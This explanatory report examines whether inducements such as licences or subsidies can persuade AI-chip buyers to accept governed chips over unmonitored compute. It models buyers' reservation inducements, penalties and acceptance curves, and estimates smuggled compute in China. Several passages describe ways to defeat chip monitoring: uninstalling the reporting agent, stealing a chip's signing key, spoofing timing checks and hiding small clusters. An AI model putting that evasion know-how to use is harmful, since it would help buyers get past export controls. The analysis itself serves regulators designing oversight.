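# Estimating whether inducements can outweigh the value of unmonitored AI computing power

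## Governed chips, unmonitored compute and the offers made to buyers

A governed chip is an AI chip whose location, identity or use an outside party can check, through either a working feature of the chip or a binding condition of its sale. Unmonitored compute is computing power whose location and use no outside party can check. Governments that restrict AI chip exports would like buyers to choose governed chips, and they can try to persuade buyers with inducements, which are benefits open only to those who accept governed chips. An inducement could be a quicker export licence, a larger quota, a subsidy or better support from the manufacturer. How large it has to be depends on how much the buyer would gain from unmonitored compute. An analyst can estimate both amounts in dollars per chip, with wide margins of error.

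The chips at issue are AI accelerators, processors that carry out very large numbers of multiplications and additions at the same time. Training and running AI models both consist mostly of this arithmetic. The best-known accelerators are the graphics processing units (GPUs) of the American company Nvidia. Its H100, from 2022, is a common unit of computing capacity, and one H100-equivalent is the capacity of one H100.

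A single accelerator is of little use for building a leading model, so developers connect thousands of them with fast links to work on one model together. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a report on a workshop of hardware-security, machine-learning and policy researchers, states that a leading system typically uses more than 100,000 H100s and that the computation in the largest training runs had grown more than fourfold a year for a decade. Regulators therefore care about quantity. A few dozen chips missing from a warehouse matter much less than a steady flow, and a buyer's consent to monitoring matters in proportion to the number of chips it covers. Chips are also easier to regulate than data or algorithms, because nobody can copy them and only a handful of companies can make them.

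### Levels of monitoring

The lightest form of monitoring establishes that a particular chip is genuine and roughly where it is. Nvidia already offers this through Fleet Intelligence, a free service it opened to data-centre customers in May 2026. The owner installs a small program, or agent, on each server. Nvidia says the agent sends readings of power, temperature, load and faults to its cloud and changes nothing on the machine. On Blackwell and Vera Rubin, Nvidia's two newest generations, the service also collects measurements of the chip's internal software, signed with the chip's own digital certificate. Nvidia compares these with reference values to confirm that nobody has tampered with the chip.

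The older H100 can join the service, but without the signed check. Nvidia's release notes for *Fleet Intelligence* list the H100's predecessor, the A100, as eligible only from version 1.4 of the software. For both chips, an auditor has to trust what a program on the owner's server reports.

A governed chip could also report how much it computes, so that an inspector could check a developer's account of a training run against the work its chips had done. The H100 already has counters for arithmetic operations, memory traffic and power draw, but Nvidia designed them for debugging. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, a survey of twenty monitoring and enforcement mechanisms, Ansari (2026) judged these counters the weakest basis for a meter that has to withstand a hostile owner. A more secure meter would sit in a protected part of the chip and sign its own readings. Ansari placed such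 meters in the research stage and cited an estimate of 18 months to four years for development, with another four years before enough chips in use would have them. The load figures in Fleet Intelligence are much more limited, since they show only how busy a GPU is, and only while its owner keeps the agent running.

Limits on linking chips would restrict what the owner can do, as well as inform the inspector. O'Gara and colleagues describe two designs. In one, the manufacturer assembles a fixed group of chips that exchange data quickly with each other but slowly with anything outside, which makes it hard to combine several groups for a large training run. The other gives each chip a cryptographic identity and a cap on how many others it may connect to, which a regulator can raise or lower. No chip on sale has either, and Ansari rated the on-chip versions speculative. Limits on linking may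 also be becoming less useful, because newer training methods need much less traffic between chips. Start-ups have already trained models of up to 10 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model) across continents at ordinary internet speeds, although these models are small compared with the leading systems.

Remote disabling is the most intrusive level. Under what researchers call offline licensing, a chip runs only while it holds a signed digital licence for a set amount of work. When the allowance runs out, the chip slows down or stops until the owner obtains a new licence. Intel already sells processors with features that customers unlock in a similar way, but for AI chips the idea remains a proposal, which Nvidia opposes. Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia opposes potential kill switch feature in exported chips* (2025) quotes a company statement that its chips "do not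 and should not have kill switches and backdoors", on the ground that such a switch would give hackers a way in. Ansari thought the political objection harder to meet than the engineering one, since few governments would want a foreign power to be able to switch off their data centres.

An offer made at the end of 2026 can therefore require a buyer to accept little more than a check of identity and approximate location, plus some readings of load and power. A buyer could want a far larger sum to accept a remote off-switch than to accept a location check.

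### How a location check works

Satellite positioning is poorly suited to verifying a chip's location, because the signals do not get through the walls of a data centre and an owner can fake them. The usual alternative is to time an exchange of messages. A server at a known place, called a landmark, sends the chip a random challenge over the internet. The chip signs its reply with a secret key that exists only inside that chip, and the landmark checks the signature and records how long the exchange took. No signal travels faster than light, so if the round trip took a time *t*, the chip can be no farther away than *ct*/2, where *c* is the speed of light. This is 150 kilometres for each thousandth of a second.

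Suppose a chip is meant to be in Kuala Lumpur and a landmark there receives a valid reply from it after six milliseconds. The chip must then be within 900 kilometres of the landmark, so it cannot be in China, whose mainland is more than 1,500 kilometres away. The reply does not show which building the chip is in, but enforcing export controls does not require that precision. With several landmarks, the regulator can draw a circle around each one and look for the chip where the circles overlap.

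Real networks add delay through detours and congestion, so a chip can look farther away than it is even when its owner is complying. An owner gains little by slowing the reply, because a regulator can treat any chip that might be in a forbidden place as if it were there. Speeding up the reply is a better attack when the regulator estimates distance from typical internet delays, because a private line can be faster. To counter this, O'Gara and colleagues recommend using many landmarks and repeating the measurements. The worst failure is theft of the secret key, because a second device with the key could answer from the approved address while the real chip worked somewhere else.

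A location verification system would cost little to run compared with the price of the chips. Transformer's September 2025 article *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* cited estimates from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, that the software update might cost under a million dollars and that the system would need 100 to 500 landmark servers, each costing about $25,000 a year. The servers would therefore cost $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year in total, or $25 to $125 per chip if spread over 100,000 chips.

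Nvidia's own method appears to be a simple version of the timing check. PC Guide's *Nvidia can now track the location of AI GPUs*, relaying a Reuters report, says the tool uses the communication delay between a GPU and Nvidia's servers and is about as accurate as locating a computer by its internet address. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre at Georgetown University, puts the accuracy at about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That is enough to tell Malaysia from China, but less useful for a data centre near a restricted country's border.

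A bigger weakness than imprecision is probably that a smuggler can remove the agent or disconnect the server, so he has no need to fake a location. A chip without a remote off-switch works just as well after it stops reporting, and whether the smuggler faces consequences depends on whether Nvidia or the US government notices and acts.

### Where unmonitored compute comes from

Much unmonitored compute is ordinary hardware that firms bought lawfully before anyone offered monitoring. O'Gara and colleagues warned that manufacturers were making more and more chips without governance features, and that each year of delay would add to the stock that regulators find hard to reach. Software that works on chips already in service is therefore valuable. Nvidia's extension of Fleet Intelligence to the A100 brings some old hardware within reach, but only where the owner agrees to install the software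 agent.

Diverted chips are chips that leave the authorised chain of sale. Erich Grunewald of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy told Transformer that a shell company or distributor in a third country such as Malaysia usually imports the GPUs legally, relabels them, ships them to China and disappears. Consignments range from a handful of chips to 10,000. The article also cited a *Financial Times* investigation that traced $1 billion of Nvidia chips into China within three months. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had said earlier in 2025 that there was no evidence of any diversion. Mint's *Nvidia announces expanded national security, export control compliance programs* reported that by late 2026 members of the US Congress were examining allegations, so far unproven, that chips had reached China through Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company. Diverted chips sell at their own prices,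 which are some of the best evidence of what unmonitored compute is worth.

A buyer in China can also buy domestic accelerators from firms such as Huawei and Cambricon, which come with no American conditions of sale. In September 2025 these chips were far behind Nvidia's best in quality and volume, though China was reportedly planning to triple its output within a year. Their quality limits the conditions that can be attached to any American offer, because a buyer with a tolerable local substitute can refuse.

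Finally, a company can rent capacity abroad without owning a chip. Specialist cloud firms, called neoclouds, buy accelerators in bulk and rent them out by the hour. A US rule of November 2026 tightened control over remote access, and Tom's Hardware reported in *Nvidia announces expanded National Security and Export Controls Compliance programs* that Nvidia had warned its neocloud customers to hold their Chinese clients to 49 per cent. Location checks do very little about renting. A GPU in Johor that passes every timing test may be running jobs for a tenant whom no outside party has identified, so the chip counts as governed even though its use is unmonitored.

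### Nvidia's requirement of November 2026

On 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced that it would require neoclouds outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence tool, so that they could verify the identity and location of their chips in audits by the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces export controls. Nvidia said that the tool already covered more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs and that the company would keep inspecting customers' sites after delivery. Huang was due to answer questions in Congress the next day about how Nvidia's chips had reached China.

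The figure of 100,000 GPUs is modest, about the number of chips that O'Gara and colleagues ascribed to one leading developer. Nvidia described the service as optional when it introduced it in 2025, so the owners of those GPUs presumably signed up voluntarily and for no reward beyond the service itself, which helps operators find failing parts and idle machines. Some buyers therefore need no payment to accept this level of monitoring, and may even be willing to pay for it. They are the buyers with the least to hide, so their behaviour is a poor guide to what it would take to persuade the rest.

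The announcement sets a condition of sale and offers no reward for agreeing to it. Nvidia named no start date and no penalty for refusing, and the wording does not make clear whether the requirement applies to chips that neoclouds already own. The requirement does not cover other foreign customers who buy for their own use, such as a telephone company or a university.

Under an inducement, a buyer can still purchase the same chip from the same dealer without monitoring, so the benefit has to outweigh the appeal of unmonitored use. A condition, if Nvidia enforces it, removes that option, and the neocloud must choose between a governed Nvidia chip and something worse, such as a smuggled chip, a rival's product or no chip. A condition can therefore change behaviour without a benefit, but it can also push some buyers towards sellers who do not vet them. The Chip Security Act, a bill before Congress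 that would require location checks on exported chips, also relies on compulsion.

Some in the trade would like a true inducement, in which they accept monitoring in exchange for an export licence rather than simply being required to accept it. Richard Rudometkin, a sales executive at International Computer Concepts, an American reseller with customers in Malaysia, told Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, that his company would adopt Nvidia's tool if promising to do so helped it to "get approved" for shipments there. O'Gara and colleagues argue that a regulator who can see where chips are has less need to keep them out of third countries, and can let manufacturers sell to more customers. They add that governments might need extremely high confidence in the checks before relaxing their controls.

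### The question in its exact form

Whether such bargains can work depends on the buyer. A legitimate buyer may lawfully buy governed chips and has no use for them that monitoring would stop. Export rules forbid the sale to a barred buyer, whatever it wants the chips for. An evasion-minded buyer wants compute partly for a use, a user or a resale that monitoring would expose or stop. Each buyer's reservation inducement is the smallest benefit, in dollars per chip, that would lead it to choose the governed chip.

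The question is then which buyers would gain more from the largest plausible inducement than from staying unmonitored. The largest plausible inducement is the most that a government or manufacturer could realistically give. The value of staying unmonitored is what the buyer's best unmonitored option is worth to it, after allowing for the risk of getting caught. A regulator can raise either the inducement or the cost of evasion, and a dollar added to one has the same effect as a dollar added to the other. Ansari argues that protection against tampering need not be perfect so long as it makes circumvention more expensive than compliance for commercial and other non-state actors.

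## The buyer's decision written as a calculation

A buyer choosing between a governed and an unmonitored chip can work out what each would leave it with after all costs. The governed chip brings in *v_g*, the value of the ordinary work the chip does, plus the inducement *I*. Against that the buyer pays the price *p_g* and bears *c*, the ordinary cost of being monitored, such as staff time, extra contract terms and hours lost when a check goes wrong. Its net gain is

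*v_g* + *I* − *p_g* − *c*

The unmonitored chip brings in its own working value, *v_u*, and also *h*, the value of any uses that monitoring would have stopped. The buyer pays *p_u* and, if it obtained the chip unlawfully, runs a risk of punishment worth *e*, the expected penalty. Its net gain is

*v_u* + *h* − *p_u* − *e*

The buyer chooses the governed chip when the gain from it is at least as large as the gain from the unmonitored one. Moving everything except *I* to one side gives the reservation inducement, *R*:

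*R* = *c* + *h* + (*v_u* − *v_g*) − (*p_u* − *p_g*) − *e*

The buyer accepts if the inducement, *I*, is at least *R*, the smallest reward the buyer would accept for choosing the governed chip. *R* rises with the cost of monitoring and the value of forbidden uses. It falls if the governed chip does ordinary work better, or if unmonitored computing power has a higher price or carries greater legal risk. If *R* is negative, the buyer would choose the governed chip without any reward.

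### Putting every term in dollars per chip

Each amount has to cover the same period, the working life of one chip. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty with commentary, puts that life at "typically only a few years". An analyst therefore adds up a few years of costs and discounts the later ones, because a dollar due in three years is worth less than a dollar today. If monitoring costs $630 per chip at the end of each year for four years, and the buyer discounts at 10 per cent a year, *c* comes to about $2,000.

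One-off costs per chip fall as the order grows. A legal review costing $200,000 adds $2,000 per chip to an order of 100 chips but only $20 per chip to an order of 10,000. Some running costs grow with the number of chips. O'Gara and colleagues point out that false alerts can be rare for any one chip and still be a nuisance in a cluster of thousands. If each chip raised one false alert every ten years, an operator with 5,000 chips would get more than one a day. O'Gara and colleagues also mention sealed enclosures, which protect a chip from tampering but can stop the owner's engineers from repairing it.

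If the buyer already owns unmonitored chips, the price of the unmonitored option, *p_u*, is only what it could get by selling them now, because the money it paid for them is already spent. This makes old chips hard to displace, because the buyer compares their resale value with the full price of a new chip. If the buyer would rent unmonitored chips, *p_u* is the rent over the same period. Rent usually covers electricity, the building and staff, so the analyst has to add those costs to the price of the governed chip before comparing the two.

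The formula becomes much shorter when a buyer can switch a chip from unmonitored to governed. The owner of an H100 can do this today by installing Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence agent. The chip and its price are the same either way, so those terms cancel, leaving *R* = *c* + *h* − *e*, where *e* is zero if the owner bought the chip lawfully.

Each benefit must be counted only once. Repairs and software updates that come with every governed chip belong in *v_g*, while engineers whom the manufacturer sends only as a reward for accepting monitoring belong in *I*.

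The value of *h* depends on the level of monitoring as well as on the buyer. A location check would stop a buyer from reselling its chips into China but not from running a secret project in the approved building. For a buyer running such a project, *h* is zero under a location check and could be very large under a meter that reports what the chip is computing.

### Two invented buyers

The two buyers below, a cloud firm and a laboratory, and their figures are invented to show how the formula works. Both face monitoring strict enough to expose a hidden project. The cloud firm rents out computing power and has nothing to hide. It could lawfully buy the same kind of chip without monitoring at the same price. The laboratory wants some of its chips for a secret project and would get its unmonitored chips from smugglers.

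| Dollars per chip over its life | Cloud firm | Laboratory with a hidden project |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of being monitored, *c* | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Value of uses that monitoring would stop, *h* | 0 | 60,000 |
| Difference in working value, *v_u* − *v_g* | −5,000 | −5,000 |
| Price gap, *p_u* − *p_g* | 0 | 30,000 |
| Expected penalty, *e* | 0 | 5,000 |
| Reservation inducement, *R* | −3,000 | 22,000 |

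For the cloud firm, *R* = 2,000 + 0 − 5,000 − 0 − 0 = −3,000. It prefers the governed chip because better support is worth $5,000 to it and monitoring costs only $2,000. A government subsidy would pay the firm for a choice it would make anyway. If the cost of monitoring, *c*, rose above $5,000, the firm would need a reward to choose the governed chip.

For the laboratory, *R* = 2,000 + 60,000 − (5,000 + 30,000 + 5,000) = 22,000. The smuggled chip costs $30,000 more, works less well and could get the laboratory into trouble, but the hidden project is worth enough to outweigh these drawbacks. An inducement of $22,000 per chip would be just enough to persuade the laboratory not to buy smuggled chips.

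Without *h*, the laboratory's terms add up to −$38,000, so it would need no inducement if the project were worth less than $38,000 per chip. If the project were worth $90,000 per chip, *R* would be $52,000. An error of a few hundred dollars in *c* matters little by comparison. The buyer has more reason to conceal *h* than any other term, so an analyst will usually have to estimate it from what similar buyers have paid to avoid monitoring.

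### The expected penalty

The usual way to estimate *e* comes from Gary Becker's *Crime and Punishment* (1974), the reprint of an essay on the economics of crime from 1968. Becker supposes that a person commits an offence if he expects to do better by it than by using his time and money in some other way. Let *Y* be the offender's income from the offence, *q* the chance of conviction and *L* the punishment converted into money. Becker then writes the expected benefit as

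*q* × *U*(*Y* − *L*) + (1 − *q*) × *U*(*Y*)

where *U* is the worth that the offender attaches to a sum of money. If every dollar is worth the same to him, the expression reduces to *Y* − *qL*. The threat of punishment therefore costs him *qL*, and this is *e*. A 10 per cent chance of losing $50,000 per chip gives the laboratory's figure of $5,000, as does a 2 per cent chance of losing $250,000.

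Becker's model also allows for inducements, because higher income from lawful activities reduces the incentive to offend, just as a harsher penalty does. The laboratory would switch without any inducement if *e* were $27,000 instead of $5,000. At a 10 per cent chance of being caught, that would require a loss of $270,000 per chip.

Two penalties with the same average can have different effects on a buyer that dislikes risk. Suppose a firm has assets of $300,000 per chip and values each doubling of its wealth equally, a common way to represent caution. The 10 per cent chance of losing $50,000 is then as bad for it as a certain loss of about $5,400, but the 2 per cent chance of losing $250,000 is as bad as a certain loss of about $10,600. Rare, ruinous penalties therefore deter such a firm more than frequent, moderate ones. The reverse is true for people who enjoy risk, and Becker cites studies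 of seven serious crimes in the United States in which offences responded more to the likelihood of conviction than to the length of the sentence. Findings about these crimes may not apply well to companies that buy processors.

The calculation needs the chance of being caught over the chip's whole life. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) shows how to calculate this kind of cumulative chance for companies that handle personal data. An auditor who checks 8 of a company's 20 controls, and spots a faulty one 80 per cent of the time, has a 32 per cent chance of catching a given fault in one audit and a 68.6 per cent chance over three yearly audits. By the same arithmetic, a 2 per cent yearly chance of discovery becomes nearly 8 per cent over four years. This assumes that each year's search is independent. If inspectors miss a site because it is well hidden, they will probably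 miss it again, and the four-year chance will be closer to 2 per cent.

The size of the site also matters a great deal. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) conclude in *How to Catch a GPU* that sites of 10,000 H100-equivalents, which draw about 10 megawatts, are still mostly detectable, chiefly by satellite, because their cooling equipment looks out of place on a building of that size. At 1,000 H100-equivalents, the cooling units resemble those on a hospital or supermarket, and a site of 100 fits inside a 12-metre shipping container. They acknowledge that the 10,000 figure comes from a single analysis of satellite images, and it assumes that nobody is trying to hide the site. They think an owner who did try might conceal even a site of 10,000 to 100,000. For a buyer who needs only a few hundred chips, *q* may be close to zero unless an employee or supplier talks. Finding a site also does not prove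 that its owner broke the law or guarantee punishment.

The calculation is least reliable when a company treats fines as a cost of doing business. Becker calls a fine the price of an offence, and a company that thinks the same way will keep buying smuggled chips as long as the profit exceeds the average fine. An analyst who takes *L* from the maximum penalty in the statute, or assumes that a conviction would shame the company into stopping, will overestimate *e*. A fine also cannot take more than the offender has, so a shell company that imports one consignment and then closes has almost nothing to lose. Becker recognised this limit and thought courts would need other punishments for offenders who could not pay.

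Prison raises a different difficulty, because the person who might go there is not the company that keeps the profit. Becker converts a prison term into money by adding the prisoner's lost earnings to the value he places on his freedom. If an executive regards a sentence as equivalent to losing $10 million and sees a 1 per cent chance of one, his expected loss is $100,000, or $100 per chip on an order of 1,000 chips. Included in *e*, that looks trivial beside a profit of $27,000 per chip. But the executive does not receive the $27 million, and he may refuse to sign. His refusal can stop the whole order, which a per-chip figure does not represent well.

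If the law punishes only the seller, the buyer risks losing little more than a deposit or a seized shipment, so *e* is small, but the seller's risk still affects the buyer through the price. Becker notes that in a competitive illegal trade, criminals' income must cover their time, including time in prison, and compensate them for risk. Part of the laboratory's $30,000 price gap would be that compensation, so counting the seller's possible punishment again in *e* would make *R* too low. If the whole $5,000 in the laboratory's column were the smuggler's risk, the correct *R* would be $27,000.

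### From one buyer to many

A government makes its offer to many buyers at once, and each has its own *R*. The share who accept is the share whose *R* is no higher than the offer. An analyst can't count this share directly because she knows only some of what matters to each buyer, so she has to treat the rest as chance.

Economists often handle this with a logit model, a method that goes back to McFadden's *Conditional Logit Analysis of Qualitative Choice Behavior* (1972). Train, in *Discrete Choice Methods with Simulation*, counts a firm's decision about which technology to use among the choices that such models describe. The analyst gives each option a value that she can estimate plus a random amount for everything she cannot see. In their lecture notes, Imbens and Wooldridge (2007) list the assumptions: the random amounts are independent across options and across people, and they follow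 the type I extreme value distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a longer tail on the right. EPFL's *Binary choice*, a set of lecture slides from the Swiss university, shows that with only two options the difference between two such amounts follows the logistic distribution, which is symmetrical. The share of buyers who accept an offer *I* is then

share = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*I* − *R_m*) / *s*))

Here exp is the exponential function. *R_m* is the reservation inducement of the middle buyer, so half the buyers accept when the offer equals *R_m*. The spread *s*, in dollars, measures how much buyers differ in ways the analyst has not accounted for. The offer has to rise by about 2.2 times *s* to increase acceptance from a quarter of buyers to three quarters.

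The table shows an invented group of buyers who resemble the laboratory, with *R_m* at $22,000, for two values of the spread.

| Offer per chip | Share accepting if *s* = $5,000 | Share accepting if *s* = $15,000 |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | 1% | 19% |
| $10,000 | 8% | 31% |
| $22,000 | 50% | 50% |
| $30,000 | 83% | 63% |
| $40,000 | 97% | 77% |

When the spread *s* is narrow, almost no buyers accept a small offer and nearly all accept a large one. When it is wide, some buyers accept for free and others refuse generous offers. Bierlaire's *Derivation of the logit model* covers the two extremes, using a scale parameter that is the inverse of *s*. As *s* grows without limit, every option becomes equally likely, so half the buyers would accept whatever the offer. As *s* shrinks to zero, nobody accepts an offer below *R_m* and everybody accepts one above it.

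Bierlaire also warns that data normally cannot separate the scale from the weights buyers attach to each feature. Here every term is in dollars, which fixes the weights, so an analyst could estimate the spread from how buyers respond to different offers. If 8 per cent accepted $10,000 and 50 per cent accepted $22,000, *s* would be about $4,900. With data on only one offer, the analyst could not tell a high *R_m* from a wide spread and would have to report results for several values of both.

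A single curve also fits badly when a market contains distinct kinds of buyer. In a hypothetical market of 100 buyers of one chip each, 90 resemble the cloud firm, with *R_m* at −$3,000 and *s* at $2,000, and ten resemble the laboratory, with *R_m* at $22,000 and *s* at $5,000. With no inducement, about 74 of the 100 accept. An offer of $10,000 raises this to about 91, but fewer than one of the ten laboratories would be expected to accept. If the government paid in cash, it would spend about $907,000, or $53,000 for each of the 17 extra acceptances, because most of the money would go to buyers who would have accepted anyway. The analyst should therefore draw a separate curve for each kind of buyer and weight each by the number of chips it would buy.

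Treating buyers as independent is also a strong assumption. If one government tells all its companies to refuse American monitoring, their decisions will be correlated, and the smooth curve won't show this.

### Buyers who take both kinds of chip

The calculation so far assumes that the buyer picks one kind of chip, but a large buyer can use both. Suppose the laboratory needs 1,000 chips, 900 for ordinary research and 100 for the hidden project. Monitoring the 900 would stop nothing that the laboratory wants to do, so *h* is zero and *R* is −$38,000 for those chips, and it will gladly use governed ones. *R* is still $22,000 for the other 100. If a government offers $10,000 for every governed chip, the laboratory collects $9 million on the 900 and continues the hidden project on 100 ungoverned chips. Ninety per cent of its chips are then governed, but monitoring has not stopped any of its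 work.

The bargain could make the hidden project larger. A laboratory that owns only unmonitored chips has to divide them between ordinary and secret work. If it receives a generous quota of governed chips, it can move the ordinary work onto them and use all its unmonitored chips for the secret work. Separating the two also makes the secret work easier to hide, since 100 chips are much harder to find than 1,000.

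A government can respond by attaching the inducement to the whole fleet, so that a buyer found with any unmonitored chip loses the inducement on all the others. The laboratory would gain $2.2 million by keeping its 100 hidden chips, which is 100 times $22,000. Giving them up and buying governed chips instead would earn it 100 further inducements and remove the risk of losing the other 900. With *q* as the chance of discovery, it gives them up if

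*I* × (100 + 900*q*) ≥ 2,200,000

How much such a clause saves the government depends on how likely it is to find hidden chips. If discovery were certain, $2,200 per chip would be enough. At a 10 per cent chance of discovery, the government would have to offer about $11,600 per chip on all 1,000 chips, and if it had no way of finding the hidden ones, it would again have to offer $22,000.

Hidden sites are difficult to find. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) lists inspections, satellite and infrared images, news reports and the records of firms that supply data centres with specialised parts as ways to find them. It adds that inspectors' task is harder when developers spread training over many smaller clusters. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that if inspectors cannot find hidden sites, the regime covers "only the compute that actors choose to show". They were writing about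 treaties between states, but the same applies to a bargain with a single company.

### What an inducement cannot replace

The term *h* stands for the uses that monitoring is meant to prevent. No inducement can restore these uses, because a governed chip that allowed them would defeat the purpose of monitoring. The government can only offer the buyer something else of equal value, and whether this works depends on why the buyer wanted the forbidden use.

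A buyer who plans to resell chips at a profit wants money, so a payment can replace what he would gain. If the profit is $60,000 per chip, a large enough payment would in principle persuade him to stop. But it would also reward him for having been ready to smuggle, and it would give honest buyers a reason to claim that they had been tempted too.

A laboratory that wants the hidden project for its own sake is much harder to compensate. Faster licences, bigger quotas and better support all make governed chips more useful, but the project cannot run on governed chips. The most that the project can add to *h* is what it would cost the laboratory to do the same work by another unmonitored route, such as renting from a provider that does not check how its chips are used. If that route is cheap, *h* is modest and a fairly small inducement could persuade the laboratory to accept governed chips. But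 the laboratory would then move the project to the other route, and a cash inducement would help pay for the move.

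## Who the buyers are, how much they hold, and who decides for them

The cloud firm and the laboratory in the worked example could both choose freely between chips and differed mainly in whether they had something to hide. Some real buyers cannot choose freely, because export rules forbid them to buy the chip or their government decides for them. Before estimating a reservation inducement, an analyst therefore needs to know whether the buyer may lawfully buy the chip, whether monitoring would stop something it wants to do, and whether the firm or its government decides.

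### What the law allows

Whether a purchase is lawful depends on the chip, its destination and where the buyer has its headquarters. Until November 2026, according to Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026), US rules required a licence for advanced GPUs going to about 40 countries. They also required one for any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo, wherever the company operated. The embargoed group has 22 members, including Russia, Iran and North Korea, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

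On 19 November 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) added Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil to the countries for which exporters need a licence, because it saw a higher than normal risk of diversion there. Buyers with an American headquarters or parent are exempt in those five countries if the exporter reports the shipments (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026).

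Whether a company may lawfully buy depends on the chip. Washington has approved ten Chinese companies, including ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent, to buy the H200, an improved version of the H100, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026). None may buy the newer Blackwell chips. An analyst who labels ByteDance "barred" without naming the chip will misjudge how much an offer of H200s could influence it.

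In the mid-2020s Chinese companies could not lawfully buy the most advanced chips but appeared to be free to rent them in other countries, and data centres in Southeast Asia grew to serve them (National Law Review, *BIS Buys a New Toaster*, 2026). Under the November rule, exporters need a licence to supply any data centre in the world that gives companies from the embargoed countries more than 12 million units of "total processing performance" (a regulatory measure of chip speed), or about 750 H100s.

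BIS also maintains that its 2023 rules already covered chips bought abroad mainly for a Chinese tenant's use, though Chinese tenants had for years thought themselves lawful customers. Morrison Foerster calls such claims about past deployments contestable. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) puts the threshold at more than half of a data centre's computing power, which presumably explains why Nvidia limits neoclouds' Chinese clients to 49 per cent. Data centres already above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence.

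### What monitoring would stop

A location check would expose any smuggled chip in China, so every barred buyer with smuggled chips appears to have something to hide. To find out whether such a buyer is also evasion-minded, an analyst can ask which of its activities monitoring would stop if it had a licence. Monitoring would not stop a video app from using chips to recommend clips, but it would stop an institute from using them to design weapons, however the institute got them.

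Until November 2026, Malaysian resellers could lawfully import H100s without a licence. Some wanted the chips only to ship them to China, so a location check would have ruined their business.

The table applies the three tests to the main kinds of buyer as things stood in early December 2026.

| Buyer | Example | May it buy Nvidia's best chips? | Would monitoring stop something it wants? | Who decides |
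|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large US cloud firms | Microsoft, Amazon, Oracle | Yes | Rarely, though a check on users could cost them Chinese tenants | The firm |
| Allied and Gulf projects | G42, Stargate UAE | Yes, where Washington has cleared the country or the buyer | No sign of it | Usually the firm, but the state in the Gulf |
| Universities and small firms | A university laboratory in Brazil | Yes, with a licence in some countries | Rarely | The institution |
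| Southeast Asian resellers and cloud firms | Megaspeed, under US scrutiny | With a licence since November 2026 | For some, resale to China or hidden Chinese tenants | The firm, under closer state supervision |
| Chinese technology companies | ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent | No, though ten may buy the H200 | Mostly not, once licensed | Beijing for official imports, the firm for the rest |
| Buyers linked to armed forces | Chinese universities with defence ties | No | Probably | The institution and the state behind it |
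| Russian and Iranian buyers | Customers of smuggling networks | No | Unknown | Unknown |

The rows don't separate buyers cleanly. Oracle is an American company that can legally buy the chips, but it also runs one of the largest clusters serving a Chinese company abroad, with ByteDance in Johor, Malaysia. Oracle would lose nothing from location checks on those chips, but it could lose a major customer if the checks also covered who uses them.

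Universities and small firms rarely have anything to hide, but the law makes few allowances for them. The November rule formally removed the small-order exception in the AI Diffusion Rule, a Biden-era regulation that BIS had never enforced. A Brazilian laboratory that wants a single server of restricted chips now needs a licence, as does a cloud company ordering thousands.

The evidence on Russia and Iran is thin. The embargo covers both countries, and *Encrypted texts reveal how Nvidia chips and U.S. tech are being smuggled* (Gerut, 2026) describes networks supplying China and Russia. The estimates of smuggled quantities in the next few pages count only chips that went to China, so they do not show how many chips Russia and Iran hold.

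### How much computing power China has

ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, from a newsletter on China and technology, puts the country's total at about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, with 90 per cent confidence that the true figure lies between 1.8 million and 4.8 million. The world total is about 20 million. ChinaTalk divides the Chinese total by source:

- about 1,026,000 rented in data centres abroad
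- about 904,000 from Huawei and other Chinese manufacturers
- about 460,000 in lawfully imported chips
- about 452,000 in smuggled chips

A colleague who started from the computing needs of China's AI models reached nearly the same total. The rented share is the least certain part of the estimate. American cloud companies would not disclose how much computing power they supply to Chinese customers, and ChinaTalk multiplied its figure for known projects by a guessed factor to account for unknown ones.

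Smuggling has been studied most closely. In *Diversion and resale* (2026), Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, estimates that smugglers moved 660,000 H100-equivalents into China through the end of 2025, with a 90 per cent interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median estimate is about 3 per cent of the world's AI computing power, or roughly what the American developer xAI owned at the time.

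Epoch AI also says that 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents would be about a third of China's compute, excluding what Chinese firms rent abroad. Its figures imply that lawful imports and domestic production supplied about 1.2 million, so the smuggled share would be about 35 per cent of the compute inside China. Including ChinaTalk's estimate of about a million rented H100-equivalents lowers the share to about 23 per cent. The 35 per cent share is the right one for judging what location checks could reach, and the 23 per cent share is the right one for judging how much Chinese firms depend on smuggling.

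### Counting smuggled chips from both ends

Smugglers have to get a chip out of the authorised supply chain and then sell it to a buyer in China. Epoch AI estimated the flow of chips at both stages by running thousands of simulations, with random draws for every uncertain quantity.

The diversion estimate starts from indictments and press investigations, which describe about 157,000 diverted or missing chips, or roughly 282,000 H100-equivalents. Nearly nine tenths of that computing power comes from two cases, one involving servers made by the American company Supermicro and the other involving the importer Megaspeed. Most of the allegations remain unproven, so Epoch AI allowed for the possibility that much less reached China. Its simulations use between zero and 50,000 chips for Megaspeed and between $1.25 billion and $2.5 billion worth of servers for Supermicro, with a further discount for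 errors in the reports.

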